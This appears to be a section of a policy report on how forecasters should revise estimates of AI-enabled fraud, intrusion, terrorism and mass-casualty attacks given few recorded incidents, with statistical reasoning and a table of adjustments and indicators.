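If attacks occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3*r*). At one attack a year, that chance is 5%. Three years without an attack therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate is three divided by the number of years without an attack, so ten such years rule out rates above about 0.3 a year.

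One attack a year is the highest rate consistent with the quiet period, not the most likely one. For mass-casualty attacks, the long historical record suggests a much lower rate. The calculation shows only that the quiet period by itself cannot establish that lower rate.

Three changes to the assumptions make the evidence weaker still:

- If investigators recognise AI's role in only half of the attacks, three years without a known case allow about two attacks a year.
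- If attackers had a capable tool for only the last six months of the three years, the limit for that period is about six a year.
- If the rate triples every year, a rate of about 0.23 in the first year still leaves a 5% chance of three quiet years, yet it implies about six attacks in the fourth.

The third case matters most for AI because both the models and their adoption have changed quickly. Adoption in the Bass model follows an S-shaped curve, which can also stay low for a long time before rising rapidly.

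Quiet periods are more informative about attacks that would be expected to be frequent. The chance of three years without an attack is 74% if the rate is 0.1 a year, 41% if it is 0.3, and 5% if it is one. Three quiet years are therefore about 15 times as likely at a rate of 0.1 as at a rate of one, but less than twice as likely as at a rate of 0.3. Three years without an AI-enabled epidemic are close to what both optimists and pessimists would expect, whereas the absence of any AI-enabled fraud over the same period would have been overwhelming evidence that criminals weren't interested.

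A lack of recorded attacks is weaker evidence for lowering forecasts than a lack of actual attacks would be. Mengesha and colleagues looked for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies and found no public source with a complete count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that incident reports rarely let anyone attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

### Different adjustments for different attacks

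Fraud and intrusion produce many cases, so forecasters can correct their mistakes within months. For fraud, the main uncertainty is how much of the AI-enabled total would not have happened without AI. Criminals who all use AI to approach more people may compete for the same victims, and they still have to launder the money. Forecasters should therefore raise their estimates of AI-enabled fraud by more than their estimates of total fraud.

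The case for raising forecasts is strongest for intrusion. AI supplies skilled labour, which many attackers lack, and the rise in autumn 2026 showed that they will use it. Forecasters should be more cautious about predicting an equal increase in damage, because intruders also have to turn access into money.

For terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the severity of an attack. They judge that AI help with planning is likely to increase the number of attempts and their chance of success. They consider greater severity only a realistic possibility, because physical obstacles remain. They do not estimate the size of these changes, and their judgements depend on attackers getting access to sufficiently capable models. The judgements also cover what more capable agents may do in future, for which there is little direct evidence.

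Lone attackers can already kill with simple weapons, and the number of attacks is usually limited by how many people are willing to carry one out. AI could still lead to more attacks by encouraging someone who is hesitating or helping them avoid the police. Chatbots will appear in more cases simply because people use them in everyday life, so forecasts of AI-enabled attacks should rise faster than forecasts of deaths.

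Forecasters who have treated a good test score as a working weapon should greatly lower their estimates of the chance of a mass-casualty attack. Those who start from the historical record should raise theirs slightly, because current models give better advice than those in the 2025 laboratory trial and nobody knows how much that helps. Even a low probability can matter a great deal. In an invented example, a 0.1% annual chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths a year, while ten attacks a year that kill two people each amount to 20. Doubling the first rate would add five times as many expected deaths as doubling the second.

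The adjustments in the table are relative to a forecast that only extrapolates from past incidents. They are judgements based on the evidence, not the output of a model.

| Type of attack | Main constraint | Does AI ease it? | Adjustment | Indicators to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Finding victims who will pay, and laundering the proceeds | Partly: it helps criminals reach and persuade people, but does less for laundering | Up for AI-enabled fraud; up slightly for total fraud | Victim surveys repeated with the same method; losses per victim; signs of AI in laundering |
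| Network intrusion | Skilled labour | Yes, especially against known weaknesses | Up clearly for AI-enabled intrusions; up moderately for all intrusions | Breach reports that organisations must file whether or not AI was involved; new packaged tools; how well cheap open models do on test networks; time from a flaw's publication to its use |
| Lone-actor violence | Willingness to attack, and avoiding detection | A little: it may offer encouragement and advice on secrecy | Up for attacks involving a chatbot; little change in total attacks or deaths | Share of plots that police stop; deaths per attack; court evidence of help that was hard to get elsewhere |
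| Mass-casualty weapons | People who have both the intent and the practical skill, plus materials | Partly: advice has improved, but physical work remains | Up slightly from a very low rate, with a wide margin of error | Laboratory trials with current models; automation of laboratory work; attempts by violent groups to recruit specialists or buy materials |
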